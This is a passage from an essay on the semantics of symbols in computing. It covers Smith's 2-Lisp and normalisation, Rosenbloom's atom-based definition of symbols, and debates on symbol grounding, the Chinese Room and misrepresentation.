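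Smith's example is `(+ 1 '2)`. The quoted part designates the numeral 2, which is a structure in memory, so the whole expression stands for the sum of a number and a numeral. That makes no more sense than adding one to the letter Q. Smith reports that every existing Lisp nevertheless returned 3.

Lisp evaluates both arguments before adding them. The 1 designates a number, which is outside the machine, so Lisp returns the numeral 1. The `'2` designates a numeral, which is inside the machine, so Lisp returns that numeral, 2. Without the apostrophe, Lisp would also have returned the numeral 2, but as a sign for the number two. The adding operation receives the same numeral in both cases, so it cannot detect that the quoted one is a mistake.

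So an expression that returns 2 could designate either a number or a numeral. A program can't always find out which beforehand, because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary expression designates something inside the machine.

People who use Lisp for arithmetic will rarely notice this, but it matters more in programs that work on other programs. Suppose such a program evaluates `''A`, which designates the quoted expression `'A`. Lisp returns `'A`. Evaluating that gives `A`, and evaluating `A` gives whatever `A` stands for. Each step may move down a level, so the programmer has to keep count of the levels. Smith thought this made it extremely awkward for a program to reason about its own structures.

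Smith guessed that the problem came in with quotation. Lisp borrows much from the λ-calculus, a notation for functions in which people simplify expressions by rewriting them as other expressions. A λ-calculus expression usually designates a function with infinitely many inputs. Rewriting could never produce that function itself, so the designers of the calculus were not tempted to return what an expression designates. Lisp added quotation, which lets expressions designate Lisp's own structures, and the machine can return those structures.

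#### Whether a computer can evaluate anything

Smith concluded that computer scientists should give up the idea of evaluation. If X is two and Y is three, the value of X + Y is the number five. If the value were a numeral, the right answer would depend on whether one used Arabic or Roman numerals, which Smith called "crazy". To evaluate an expression is therefore to produce what it designates. No computer can evaluate `(+ 2 3)` in this sense, just as none can evaluate the name "Hesperus" and return a planet.

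One could avoid this conclusion by saying that numerals in a computer stand for themselves. *Frameworks for Reasoning about Syntax that Utilize Quotation and Evaluation* (2013) does something similar when it treats a simplified Lisp as a formal language and defines the value of an expression as whatever structure the Lisp interpreter returns. On that definition, the value of `(+ 2 3)` is a numeral and `(+ 1 '2)` isn't an anomaly.

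Smith accepted that the mathematics works this way, but objected that it misrepresents what people mean. Addition is an operation on numbers, so anyone who holds that numerals designate only themselves has to say that `(+ 2 3)` has nothing to do with addition. Smith is right about the word "addition", but a programmer who gets the expected numerals may reasonably not mind. The choice between the two definitions depends on whether a theory of Lisp should describe only what Lisp does or also what its users take it to be doing.

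### Normalisation and 2-Lisp

Smith's replacement for evaluation was *normalisation*, which follows one rule in every case:

> Φ(Ψ(S)) = Φ(S), and Ψ(S) is in normal form.

The machine always returns a structure that designates the same thing as the one it started with; it never de-references. A machine that returned every expression unchanged would preserve designation too, but it would be useless. The result must also be in normal form, which guarantees that someone who types `(+ 2 3)` gets 5.

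In the λ-calculus, an expression is in normal form when the rules for simplifying it have nothing left to do. Smith could not use that definition, because he wanted to judge a machine's processing by a standard that didn't already refer to the processing rules. He required three things of a structure in normal form:

1. It is independent of context, so it designates the same thing and the machine treats it the same way wherever it occurs. The variable `X` fails, since what it designates depends on where it appears.
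2. It has no side effects. An expression that prints "hello" on its way to returning 3 fails.
3. It is stable, which means that the machine returns it unchanged in every context.

Smith then designed a dialect called 2-Lisp to follow the rule. In 2-Lisp, the kind of thing an expression designates determines the kind of structure that the machine returns:

| What the expression designates | What 2-Lisp returns |
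|---|---|
| a number | a numeral |
| truth or falsity | `$T` or `$F` |
| a structure in memory | a *handle*, which is a name for that structure, written with an apostrophe |
| a function | a *closure*, which holds the function's definition and the context it came from |
| a sequence | a *rail*, which is a row of structures in square brackets |

If X designates five and Y designates six, we can predict from this alone that `(+ X Y)` will return the numeral 11. When an expression designates a function, we can predict only that it will return a closure, not which one. No general method can decide whether two expressions designate the same function, so 2-Lisp lets different closures designate the same function.

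The difference from ordinary Lisp appears when a program refers to its own structures. In 2-Lisp, `'A` returns `'A`, because it is already the normal-form name of the atom `A`. `(CAR '(A . B))` designates the same atom, so it also returns `'A`, where ordinary Lisp would return `A`. `'2` returns `'2`, so it is still distinct from `2` when it reaches the addition operation, unlike in ordinary Lisp. 2-Lisp's test for whether something is a number returns `$T` for `3` and `$F` for `'3`.

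A 2-Lisp programmer who wants to change levels has to do so explicitly. The up arrow gives a name for whatever an expression returns, so `↑(+ 2 3)` returns `'5`. The down arrow does the reverse, so `↓'2` returns `2`.

The scheme also explains some features that Lisp programmers used to learn by rote. Ordinary Lisp has two tests for sameness, `EQ` and `EQUAL`, which can give different results for the same two lists. In 2-Lisp, the result of `=` depends on what the expressions designate. `(= [1 2 3] [1 2 3])` returns `$T` because both rails designate the same mathematical sequence. But `(= '[1 2 3] '[1 2 3])` returns `$F` because the handles designate two different structures in memory, even though their contents are the same.

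#### Two accounts of one sum

The thesis works through `(+ 2 3)` in 2-Lisp in full to illustrate Smith's distinction between Φ and Ψ. The processor looks up `+` and finds a closure whose type requires it to normalise the arguments before using them. The arguments are in the rail `[2 3]`, which is already in normal form because both elements are numerals. The processor then applies a built-in operation on numerals and returns 5.

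The account of designation includes none of these steps. The sign `+` designates the addition function, and the rail designates a sequence whose members are two and three. The function's value for that sequence is five, so the expression designates five.

The two accounts connect only at the end, where one can check that the numeral 5 designates five and is in normal form. Smith emphasised that the processor has no access to this agreement. The derivation lets *people* confirm that what the machine does remains consistent with what they take the structures to mean.

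Smith defined Φ and Ψ separately, but one can't always work them out separately. In `(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))`, the inner part sets A to 2 and then uses A. The whole expression designates three only because the machine has already set A to 2 when it reaches the last A. Smith therefore defined a larger function, Σ (sigma), that gives an expression's designation, its result and any changes to the machine all together.

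Smith built another dialect, 3-Lisp, by imagining 2-Lisp running on an infinite tower of processors, each running the one below. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) credits him with introducing computational reflection, but calls the tower "a rather mysterious construction with unclear semantics". Smith said in 1984 that he had not yet worked out the semantic equations for 3-Lisp. These doubts don't apply to 2-Lisp, which has no tower.

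### Designation as the standard for the machine

Smith disagreed with the access account. His basic principle about Lisp structures was that "how they are treated is a function of what they mean". Lisp returns 5 for `(+ 2 3)` because its designers already knew what the expression stood for and built the processor accordingly.

This order of explanation lets us ask whether a processor is *correct*. Smith compares this to asking whether a device someone built in their backyard is correct. We would first have to know what the device is for. If the builder says it is for doing whatever it does, it makes no sense to ask whether it is correct. Similarly, if the meaning of a Lisp expression is just what the processor does with it, the processor can't be wrong.

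Smith's model was logic, in which formal rules determine what one can *derive* from a set of premises, and truth determines what *follows* from them. Because logicians define these two relations separately, it is informative to prove that a set of rules is sound, meaning that whatever one can derive from some premises also follows from them. Smith thought that Prolog, a programming language based on logic, allowed the same kind of proof. Prolog takes its account of designation from logic, so people can prove that its processor draws only conclusions that follow. With Lisp, they could prove only that one description of the evaluator agreed with another.

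Smith thought access mattered. A program that examines itself needs a real causal connection to its own structures, and in 3-Lisp each handle has such a connection to the structure it names. In this respect, handles resemble the addresses in Newell and Simon's account. But Newell and Simon have a single relation, while Smith separates the causal connection from reference. For Smith, the connection does not count as reference on its own. People *take* it to be reference, and the designer has to make sure that it leads to the structure they think the handle names.

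The two accounts also differ over programs. For Newell and Simon, a program designates the process that the machine carries out. Smith found the relation harder to state, because a program can be seen either as a description of a computation or as a part of the machine that causes it. On the first view, the program designates the computation, so Φ relates the two. On the second, the computation results from processing the program, so Ψ relates them. Both views seemed natural to him, and he said it wasn't clear that anyone could reconcile them.

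### The objection that programmers supply the designation

An obvious objection to Smith is that his prior designation exists only in programmers' minds. The machine has numerals and rules for handling them. If people choose to think of the numerals as numbers, that is a fact about people, and it seems odd to include it in a theory of the machine.

Smith accepted most of this. He wrote that his account "makes an empirical claim on the minds of programmers" and that nobody could settle the claim by pointing to an existing theory or implementation. He described present computers as "causally original but semantically derivative systems", which means they act by themselves but get their meanings from people. He left open whether anyone would ever build a machine with meanings of its own.

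Smith answered that attributed meaning is still indispensable. The marks on a clock face stand for hours only because people take them to, but a clock that points to three at noon is still wrong. He argued that people can't explain why Lisp is the way it is without mentioning what they take its symbols to mean. A student who asks why `(EQUAL 3 4)` returns `NIL` needs to hear that `NIL` stands for falsity. If the teacher only describes the evaluator's steps, the student can ask why anyone built it that way.

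Smith's best evidence is an operation called `SETF`. Programmers write `(SETF (CAR X) 4)` to make 4 the first element of the list X. They know what `SETF` should do because they read `(CAR X)` as a description, "the first element of X", and expect the machine to change whatever fits it. A definition that required only that `(CAR X)` evaluate to 4 afterwards would be too weak. A machine could satisfy it by redefining `CAR` so that it always returns 4, or by replacing X with a new list that begins with 4, and no programmer would accept either.

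This shows that programmers rely on designation when they design and use a language, but not that they agree about what everything designates. By Smith's own account, nearly all of them say that quotation defers evaluation, which describes Ψ rather than what the quotation designates. He thought their theory was bad but their practice was sound, though he didn't test this on any programmers. He also found it hard to say what, if anything, instructions such as `(GO LOOP)` and `(QUIT)` designate. His approach is convincing for `(+ 2 3)` but much less so for these commands. He admitted that it treats expressions as noun phrases and explains little of interest about the parts of Lisp that behave more like verbs.

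Smith's answer also makes designation depend on observers, which the access account did not. If designation depends on what people attribute, the same machine may be correct for one group of users and incorrect for another, and nothing inside the machine determines which group is right. Smith could accept this because he wanted a standard for designing languages, and designers can ask their users what they mean. Using computers to explain where meaning comes from would require more than people's attributions.

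### Denotational and operational semantics

Computer scientists already had two ways of giving the meaning of a program. An *operational* semantics describes the steps a machine goes through to run it. A *denotational* semantics assigns it a mathematical object, such as a function from inputs to outputs. Smith regarded both as ways of describing much the same thing, namely what happens when a program runs. He therefore rejected matching Φ with denotational semantics and Ψ with operational semantics. Φ and Ψ are different relations, and one could give a denotational account of either.

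Smith argued that the object a denotational semantics assigns to an expression has to capture everything the expression might do, including changes to memory and jumps out of the middle of a procedure. Even the numeral 5 can therefore denote a complicated function involving inputs, outputs and processor states. He accepted the mathematics, but thought it should take "considerable argument" to persuade anyone that 5 stands for something other than the number five.

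Suppose a machine can only hold numerals up to a certain size, and someone uses it to add 18,000,000 and 19,000,000. The sum is too big, and the machine returns −27. Under a precise denotational semantics for this machine, `+` denotes a modified addition that gives −27 for these two numbers. In Smith's account, the expression designates 37 million, but the machine returns a numeral that designates −27. He was willing to let a language behave like this, provided its semantics made the mismatch visible.

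Smith also suggested why the confusion had lasted. In a program that manages someone's finances, the data structures stand for people and sums of money. But the terms in the program mostly stand for those data structures, which are in the machine. Programming language theorists can therefore explain much of what program terms designate without mentioning the outside world, which makes it easy to confuse what a term refers to with what the machine does.

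*The Very Idea of Dynamic Semantics* comes close to Smith's position in arguing that an adequate semantics for a programming language needs both a denotational and an operational account, and that the two have to fit together. The fit is usually called *correct* if programs with the same denotation always behave alike, and *fully abstract* if programs that behave alike in every setting also have the same denotation. Both tests compare a mathematical description of programs with their behaviour. The machine that returns −27 could pass them, as long as `+` denotes the modified addition that the machine performs. It would still fail Smith's test, because the user asked for 37 million.

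## Rosenbloom: a symbol is an atom or placeholder and need not designate anything

Smith starts from what expressions stand for and judges the machine by that, but Paul Rosenbloom's definition of a symbol doesn't require it to stand for anything. His 2023 paper defines a computational symbol as an atom, a unit that doesn't divide into other atoms and is distinct from every other atom. If Lisp handles the numeral 16 as one unit and can tell it apart from 17, the numeral is a symbol, whether or not it stands for sixteen.

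What counts as an atom must depend on the level of description. The numeral is an atom only for a program that never takes it apart. The computer stores it as a string of bits, and for the circuits that handle bits, each bit is an atom.

Newell supervised Rosenbloom's doctorate and later persuaded him to stay on and work on Soar, as Rosenbloom recalls in his memoir, *In Search of Insight* (2025). But Rosenbloom thinks that the success of neural networks has weakened Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, and he redefined symbols as part of an attempt to replace the hypothesis.

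### Reducing a notion to its essence

Rosenbloom calls his method essential analysis. He reduces a disputed notion to its essence by removing many of the elaborations that people normally build into its definition, because people often disagree about them. He then treats the elaborations as optional, uses them to map the possible variations, looks for examples of each, and works out what follows.

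In the memoir, Rosenbloom writes that a definition of this kind should "go beyond what many would find comfortable". He has redefined "computing", "architecture" and "theory" in the same way, and cites his book *On Minds* (2026) as another place where he redefines "symbol". He finds this a bit ironic, because he disliked his first philosophy course for spending so much time defining words such as "ought".

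The method doesn't determine which features to strip out. Rosenbloom quotes a dictionary that defines a symbol as something that represents something else, and another analyst could take that as the essence. He sets it aside because he is interested in how the word is used in computer science, not in the humanities and arts. Yet he says that being about something may belong to the essence of a *theory*. We therefore have to judge his choice for symbols by how useful the resulting definition is.

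Besides designation, Rosenbloom drops two features of Newell and Simon's definition. The first is that symbols are physical. Rosenbloom thinks they had good reasons to emphasise this when they were arguing against the view that mind and matter are separate substances and the idea that only humans could use symbols. He thinks they won both arguments, so the definition no longer has to mention physicality. He isn't denying that a computer's symbols are physical.

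The other is that symbols are patterns. Comparing patterns is one way to find out whether two atoms are distinct, but Rosenbloom sees no need to include a method of comparison in the definition of a symbol. Similarly, a ticket office can tell customers apart by their faces or booking numbers, but neither method is part of the definition of a customer.

### The optional properties

Rosenbloom arranges what he has removed into a small tree. A symbol may have any of these properties:

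- It may be composable, which means that it can join with other symbols to form expressions.
- It may designate, which means that it stands in for something else.
  - A declarative designation is about an object, which may be internal to the system or external to it.
  - A procedural designation is about a process.
- It may be hybrid, which means that it has a quantity attached, such as a probability.

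The small memory described earlier contains several of these. The 30 in cell 3 designates an internal object, the record in cell 30. If a camera connects that record to a wooden block, the record also designates something external. Rosenbloom places grounding under external designation. The 40 in cell 50 designates a process, because it leads to the procedure that prints a colour.

Newell and Simon use "designation" for all of these cases. When they contrast it with interpretation, it corresponds to Rosenbloom's declarative branch. Interpretation corresponds to procedural designation together with the ability to carry out the process. The bakery program that has a description of baking but no oven has procedural designation but can't carry out the process.

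Rosenbloom adds that a procedural symbol designates a process but is not part of it. The process may contain symbols of any type, including ones that designate nothing.

The classical account treats composability as almost part of the definition of a symbol, and designation and interpretation as further properties that a full symbol system needs. Rosenbloom makes all three optional. Composability means only that symbols can be joined, whether or not the meaning of the result comes from the meanings of its parts.

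Symbols in a classical system have every property in the tree except attached quantities, which makes such systems universal. Removing a property may make a system no longer universal, and Rosenbloom says one would have to check the details of each system to find out. So although he counts any system with atoms as a symbol system "of some sort", he doesn't claim that atoms alone can do everything that Newell and Simon's symbols can. The interesting question is what sort of symbol system each one is.

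### How designation became optional

Rosenbloom credits the word "placeholder" to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it informally for symbols in his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001). Rosenbloom considers it compatible with "atom", although "atom" suggests something that can't be divided and "placeholder" suggests something that holds a position for whatever may fill it, like the x in x + 2.

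A more direct source is the Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as a "standard model of the mind". They aimed to set out what researchers agree on about humanlike minds, both natural and artificial. The model describes only what existing cognitive architectures have in common, so it can't be run as a program. They worked mainly from ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. In the model, for instance, a mind has separate memories for facts and skills and works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.

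In the Standard Model of the Mind, symbols are primitive elements that relations can join into structures of any complexity. They may also carry numbers that affect how the system processes them, but they need not designate anything. Rosenbloom acknowledges in *Lessons from Mapping Sigma onto the Standard Model of the Mind* that this account of symbols involves "glossing over issues of designation, grounding" and whether symbols have internal structure.

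That admission limits how much the model supports his later definition, because a consensus document leaves out what its supporters haven't agreed on. The three researchers could describe much of a mind's machinery without settling what its symbols stand for, so the two subjects are at least separable, but this doesn't show that the symbols could function if they stood for nothing.

In Sigma, Rosenbloom's own architecture, primitive elements don't have to designate anything, and whatever meaning they have comes from how the system uses them. Rosenbloom thinks only this kind of semantics makes sense for a system that learns and develops, presumably because nobody is there to assign a meaning to each new element. Sigma also doesn't require every symbol to combine freely with others.

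In 2017, however, Rosenbloom was still reluctant to call all of these elements symbols. He normally reserved the word for elements with no built-in organisation, which excluded numbers in an ordered list and positions in a mental image. By 2023 he was applying it to every atom. Little about Sigma had to change for this, since he had already written that what to call a symbol is more a matter of definition than of science. Newell and Simon, by contrast, had insisted that their account was a scientific proposition about nature.

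### Removing the programmer's labels

McDermott gave a reason for caution about the meaning of symbols long before he called them placeholders. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticised the habits of his own field. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, one of the three mistakes he concentrated on was the use of "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. A blog post, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), quotes his remedy: a researcher who has called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034, then see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 does any part of understanding.

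The same treatment works on data. Suppose a program's memory contains these two expressions:

- `(IS-A FIDO DOG)`
- `(IS-A DOG MAMMAL)`

The program also has a rule that adds `(IS-A x z)` whenever it finds `(IS-A x y)` and `(IS-A y z)`. It therefore adds `(IS-A FIDO MAMMAL)`, and a visitor might conclude that the program knows something about dogs.

If we replace the four names with G1, G2, G3 and G4 in both the rule and the memory, the program starts with `(G1 G2 G3)` and `(G1 G3 G4)` and adds `(G1 G2 G4)`. It takes the same steps as before, but the visitor can no longer tell that it has anything to do with dogs. The same expressions could record that Oslo is in Norway and Norway is in Europe.

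The renaming has to be consistent, though. If DOG became G3 in one expression and G5 in the other, the rule would find no match and the program would add nothing. If FIDO and MAMMAL both became G2, the program could no longer distinguish a pet from a class of animals. The program must be able to recognise the same symbol again and tell different symbols apart, which is more or less what Rosenbloom puts in his definition.

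The program's symbols could still designate something after the renaming. Suppose that a camera and a recognition program had put the first expression into memory because a particular dog walked past. G2 would still depend on that dog, so in Newell's sense it would still designate the dog. Renaming removes only the meaning that an observer reads into the English words. McDermott's test therefore separates programs whose symbols have their own connections to things from programs whose symbols seem meaningful only because their names are English words.

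The case is harder on Smith's account, in which people supply the designation. The renamed program keeps its meaning for anyone who has the list of old names. A newcomer without the list could follow every step but could not judge whether the program was right.

### When two tokens are the same symbol

The renamed program works because it treats both tokens of G3 as the same symbol. Traditionally, they count as the same symbol because they share a pattern. Rosenbloom points out that this defines a symbol *intensionally*, by a condition that its tokens meet. His alternative defines a symbol *extensionally*, as the set of its tokens.

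Taken literally, the extensional definition implies that each new token of G3 would create a different symbol, because sets with different members are different sets. Two symbols that no program had ever used would both correspond to the empty set and would therefore be the same symbol. Including all *possible* tokens avoids both problems, but nobody can list those, so something other than the set itself has to determine which tokens would belong to it.

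A circuit in a computer may treat every voltage below some level as a 0 and every voltage above a higher level as a 1, so that slightly different voltages have the same effect on later steps.

*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) endorses a criticism by Kuczynski, who claims that without a semantics nothing identifies tokens as belonging to types. If he is right, Rosenbloom's atoms would need meanings before they could be atoms. The circuit looks like a counterexample, because it responds to a voltage in the same way whatever anyone takes the voltage to mean. Kuczynski could reply that the engineers had a meaning in mind when they chose which differences to ignore. That explains why someone built the circuit, but the circuit would sort voltages in the same way if it had come about by accident.

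#### Symbols in the head

Sorting symbols is harder in brains. According to the *language of thought hypothesis*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in 1975, people think by manipulating symbols in an inner language that is not English or any other natural language. As Schneider and Katz explain in *Rethinking the language of thought* (2011), nobody expects to find "brain writing". The claim is only that the brain can be accurately described, at a high level of abstraction, as using a system with a language-like structure. We therefore can't use shape to tell which mental tokens belong together.

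Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, considers three ways of sorting mental representations. One is by physical properties, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that two people who both believe that snow is white have physically matching tokens in their brains.

If we instead classify tokens by what they refer to, we group together tokens that people treat as different. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and wants not to marry his mother, but Jocasta is his mother. If his thoughts about Jocasta and about his mother contained the same symbol because they concern the same woman, we could not explain what he does.

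The remaining option is to classify a token by how it interacts with stimuli, other symbols and behaviour. The philosopher Susan Schneider defends a version of this, in which a symbol's type depends on its role in the algorithms of the brain's central system. This system combines information from different senses and produces complex thought. Neuroscientists would have to discover these algorithms to find out whether someone has, say, a symbol for jazz or Chianti.

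Schneider and Katz list her three arguments. The first is that the classical view of computation requires simple symbols to be sorted in this way. The second is that thinking could not be symbolic without this sorting. The third is that without a category defined by a symbol's *total* computational role, cognitive science will have incomplete explanations or generalisations with exceptions.

The first two arguments are persuasive, because an algorithm can respond only to differences that affect its steps. But they support sorting symbols by some part of their role, and only the third calls for sorting them by the whole role. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Language of Thought*, a review of Schneider's book, makes this point. Logicians can identify the word "and" by a couple of rules, such as the one that lets people infer "P" from "P and Q", without considering everything a person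 ever does with the word. Similarly, a chess bishop is a bishop because of its legal moves, not because of all the moves a player might make with it.

The reviewer also objects that total roles keep changing. As Oedipus learns more about Jocasta, the role of his symbol for her changes, but he still has to remember that she is his wife. Two people's total roles are also unlikely to coincide, so on Schneider's account they may never share a symbol. Aydede agrees that functional roles are fine-grained enough to separate "Jocasta" from "Mother", but thinks they can't determine which tokens match across different people.

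Schneider replies that psychologists need to match symbols only within one person. According to *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, part of her answer is that cognitive science also has laws about what people's thoughts refer to, and these laws don't mention symbols. The reviewer doubts that this covers words such as "ghost" and "soul", which arguably refer to nothing but still appear in generalisations about how people think.

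Role also seems too coarse to distinguish some symbols. Suppose the program above contains FIDO and REX and stores exactly the same information about each. A general description of FIDO's role would fit REX equally well, yet the program has two symbols and can count two dogs.

A simpler test may be enough for Rosenbloom's purposes. Two tokens in a system are of the same type if replacing one with the other would never change what the system does. FIDO and REX fail this test if a rule requires the same name in two expressions, because replacing a single FIDO with REX breaks the match. The test doesn't apply to tokens in different heads, so it can't explain what Oedipus and his neighbours have in common, but a definition of a computational symbol doesn't need to explain that.

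### Symbols that stand for nothing

Rosenbloom holds that not every symbol must designate something, though designation seems necessary *somewhere* in a system for the system to be meaningful or operational. He doesn't argue for this at length, but programs contain plausible examples. Lisp can automatically generate names much like G0034 when a program needs only a symbol that differs from all the others. On the tape of the adding machine described earlier, the blank between the two numbers separates them without standing for a number itself.

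A program that learns is a better argument for this view. Suppose it sorts photographs into groups and creates a new atom for each group. One atom may mark a haphazard collection at first, but after thousands of photographs it marks almost only bicycles. If a symbol must designate something, the atom became a symbol at some point during the sorting, even though the program stored it, compared it and combined it with others in the same way throughout. Rosenbloom can say more simply that the atom was a symbol from the start and later acquired a designation.

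Many people would nevertheless say that a symbol must, by definition, stand for something. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a long tradition in semiotics, the study of signs, that distinguishes a symbol from the object it refers to and from the concept that goes with it. In this tradition the object can be an abstraction or another symbol, but every symbol must have one.

Schneider and Katz note that someone could accept the language of thought hypothesis while rejecting meanings altogether, as the philosopher Stephen Stich did in 1983, although most of its supporters rely on meaning.

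This disagreement is partly about words. Someone who insists that symbols designate can call Rosenbloom's atoms "primitive elements", as Rosenbloom himself did in 2017, without losing anything in his description of Sigma. His usage lets one describe a system's units first and then ask which of them designate, and how, but it makes "this system contains symbols" a much weaker claim.

Smith's Tinker Toy crane shows how weak this definition is. The crane's rods and wheels are distinct, can't be divided into smaller pieces of the kit, and fit together into larger structures, so on a literal reading they are composable symbols. Rosenbloom can exclude them because he is defining *computational* symbols and a crane doesn't compute. But then he needs an account of computation that, unlike Smith's, doesn't depend on meaning.

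## Whether access to a thing is enough to refer to it

Rosenbloom can leave open what a symbol stands for, if anything, but Newell and Simon can't, because designation is part of their definition of a symbol. For them, a symbol designates whatever it enables a system to affect or respond to. Many philosophers think this kind of access isn't enough for reference. Some argue that a machine's symbols would mean nothing however much access it had. Others think a physical relation could amount to reference, but that access is the wrong one because it also connects symbols to things they don't stand for.

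### Understanding and the Chinese Room

Searle published the Chinese Room in 1980 to attack the claim that a computer with the right program would literally understand stories. He imagines sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the book to match them by shape and choose which characters to pass back. The people outside regard these exchanges as questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle would still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

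Some critics answered that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man in it doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not know what the characters meant.

Another suggestion was to put the program in a robot with a camera and arms, which would give its symbols access to the world. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more characters, and that some of the characters he handed back could make the robot's arms pick up a hamburger without his knowing it.

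This is a good argument that access doesn't produce understanding in whoever handles the symbols, but it doesn't show that the symbols fail to designate. A laboratory technician can process a blood sample labelled 4417 without knowing whose blood it is, and the label still designates one patient. Searle could say that it does so only because someone at the hospital assigned it, but that is a different objection, about where the label's meaning comes from.

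### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad developed this second objection in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle was concerned with understanding, whereas Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, whether or not the system understands anything.

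Harnad put together a definition of a symbol system from the work of Newell, Pylyshyn, Fodor and the founders of the theory of computation:

1. The system has physical tokens, whose shapes are arbitrary.
2. It manipulates them by explicit rules.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The manipulation depends only on the tokens' shapes, not on their meanings.
5. It consists of combining and recombining tokens.
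6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are strings made from these.
8. A semantic mapping can assign meanings to the whole system in a systematic way.

This definition, like Newell and Simon's, excludes a thermostat, because no string of tokens inside it states the rule it seems to follow.

The eighth condition requires only that somebody *could* assign meanings to the tokens. Harnad describes such meanings as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", like those of the words in a book. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner can't find out what any of them mean from the dictionary alone. An adult who already has a language and knows something about the world might just manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would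 have nothing to start from, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic machine is in this position.

Harnad proposed to attach the simplest symbols to two kinds of representation that aren't symbols. An *iconic* representation is an analogue copy of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. By comparing icons, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But it can't use icons alone to decide which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. For that it needs a *categorical* representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples. The category's name, "horse", is then a symbol grounded in these representations.

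If the system grounds "stripes" in the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes" alone. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description.

Harnad's proposal explains how a system could connect words with what it sees. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it only connects a word to a sensory pattern, which is another representation, and doesn't explain how that pattern comes to be about horses. Harnad's answer is that the connection between icon and horse is purely causal, and he accepts that an icon no more *means* a horse than the image in a camera does. But then his symbols depend on the same kind of causal chain that led from the green block through the camera to cell 30, so his solution is closer to Newell's account than his criticism suggests.

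### Access through cameras and limbs

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist who had worked on one of the first mobile robots, defended Newell and Simon along these lines in 2007. He pointed out that their definition allows objects outside the machine. A system can affect or respond to such objects only if it can act and perceive, so the definition already requires a connection to the world. Nilsson thought critics who accused Newell and Simon of ignoring grounding had overlooked this.

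He was right that Harnad's eight conditions leave out designation in Newell and Simon's sense and require only that a semantic mapping be possible, so it is unsurprising that Harnad's symbol systems lack a connection to the world. But requiring a connection doesn't explain what kind would be enough. Harnad had already considered the reply that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way", and he thought that finding the right way was nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. If every definition in the Chinese dictionary came with such a connection, he says, we would hardly need the words being defined.

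In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) answered researchers who held that people mostly act by responding directly to their surroundings, without plans or internal representations, and that symbol systems are therefore a poor model of everyday behaviour. Vera and Simon replied that symbol systems had never been closed off from their surroundings. When a cat comes into view, perception creates a symbol, CAT, which designates the animal and not the word. The symbol gives access to what memory holds about cats. It may also lead, with or without a plan, to a motor symbol for petting, which the system turns into movement. Perception and movement connect the system's symbols to the world and so provide "the operational definitions of its symbols".

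Vera and Simon admit that only a small part of what symbols denote works like this. For "China" or "empirically true", they say, the connection is complex and highly indirect, and in a footnote they refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke for a full theory. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" referred to elms, because other speakers can tell the difference and he relies on them. Kripke held that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, provided that later speakers picked it up from earlier ones. Vera and Simon concede a good deal by pointing to these theories, because on both of them what a word refers to depends partly on other people, and a speaker may have very poor access to the thing it refers to.

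### Absent, fictional and abstract things

The access account works fairly well for things in the past. Suppose a library's program lists *The Waste Land* under T. S. Eliot. Nobody can affect Eliot now, but the listing depends on what he wrote, so the symbol gives the program access to him in Newell's sense. But the listing also depends on the publisher who printed the title page and the cataloguer who typed the entry, even though it isn't about either of them.

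Reference to future things is harder to explain by access. A bank's program can hold an account for a couple's first grandchild twenty years before the birth, but nothing the program does now can depend on a child who doesn't yet exist.

A program that answers questions about Sherlock Holmes depends on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. But "Holmes" isn't a name for the stories, because what the program says about Holmes, such as that he lived in Baker Street, isn't true of them. Newell's 1989 account limits access to structures in memory, which implies that the symbol leads to a record about Holmes. It does, but a symbol for Napoleon leads to a record in the same way, so the account doesn't explain the difference between a fictional character and a real person.

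Numbers don't fit the definition. A program whose behaviour depends on something would behave differently if that thing were different. But nobody can say what it would be for the number five to be different. The program has access to numerals, but the definition leaves out the step from numerals to numbers, which Smith put at the start of his account.

### How a symbol can be mistaken

Suppose a robot stores CAT when it sees a cat. One evening a fox runs past, and the robot stores CAT and puts out cat food. Its behaviour depended on the fox, so according to the access definition, CAT designated the fox and the robot made no mistake. Considering the robot's behaviour over a whole year doesn't help, because it stores CAT in response to both cats and foxes at dusk. CAT would then mean *cat or fox at dusk*, and the robot would still be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls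 this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

Vera and Simon acknowledge that storing CAT doesn't guarantee that a cat is there, because that depends on how accurate the perceptual process is. But storing CAT when a fox is there counts as inaccurate only if CAT already stands for cats and not for foxes, and access was supposed to explain why it does.

Measuring the dependence more precisely doesn't help either. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift everything they see to the left. At first, this person reaches too far to the left. Yet their brain states carry just as much information about the objects as those of someone without prisms, because each position still produces its own state. Correlation alone therefore can't show which of the two is misrepresenting where things are.

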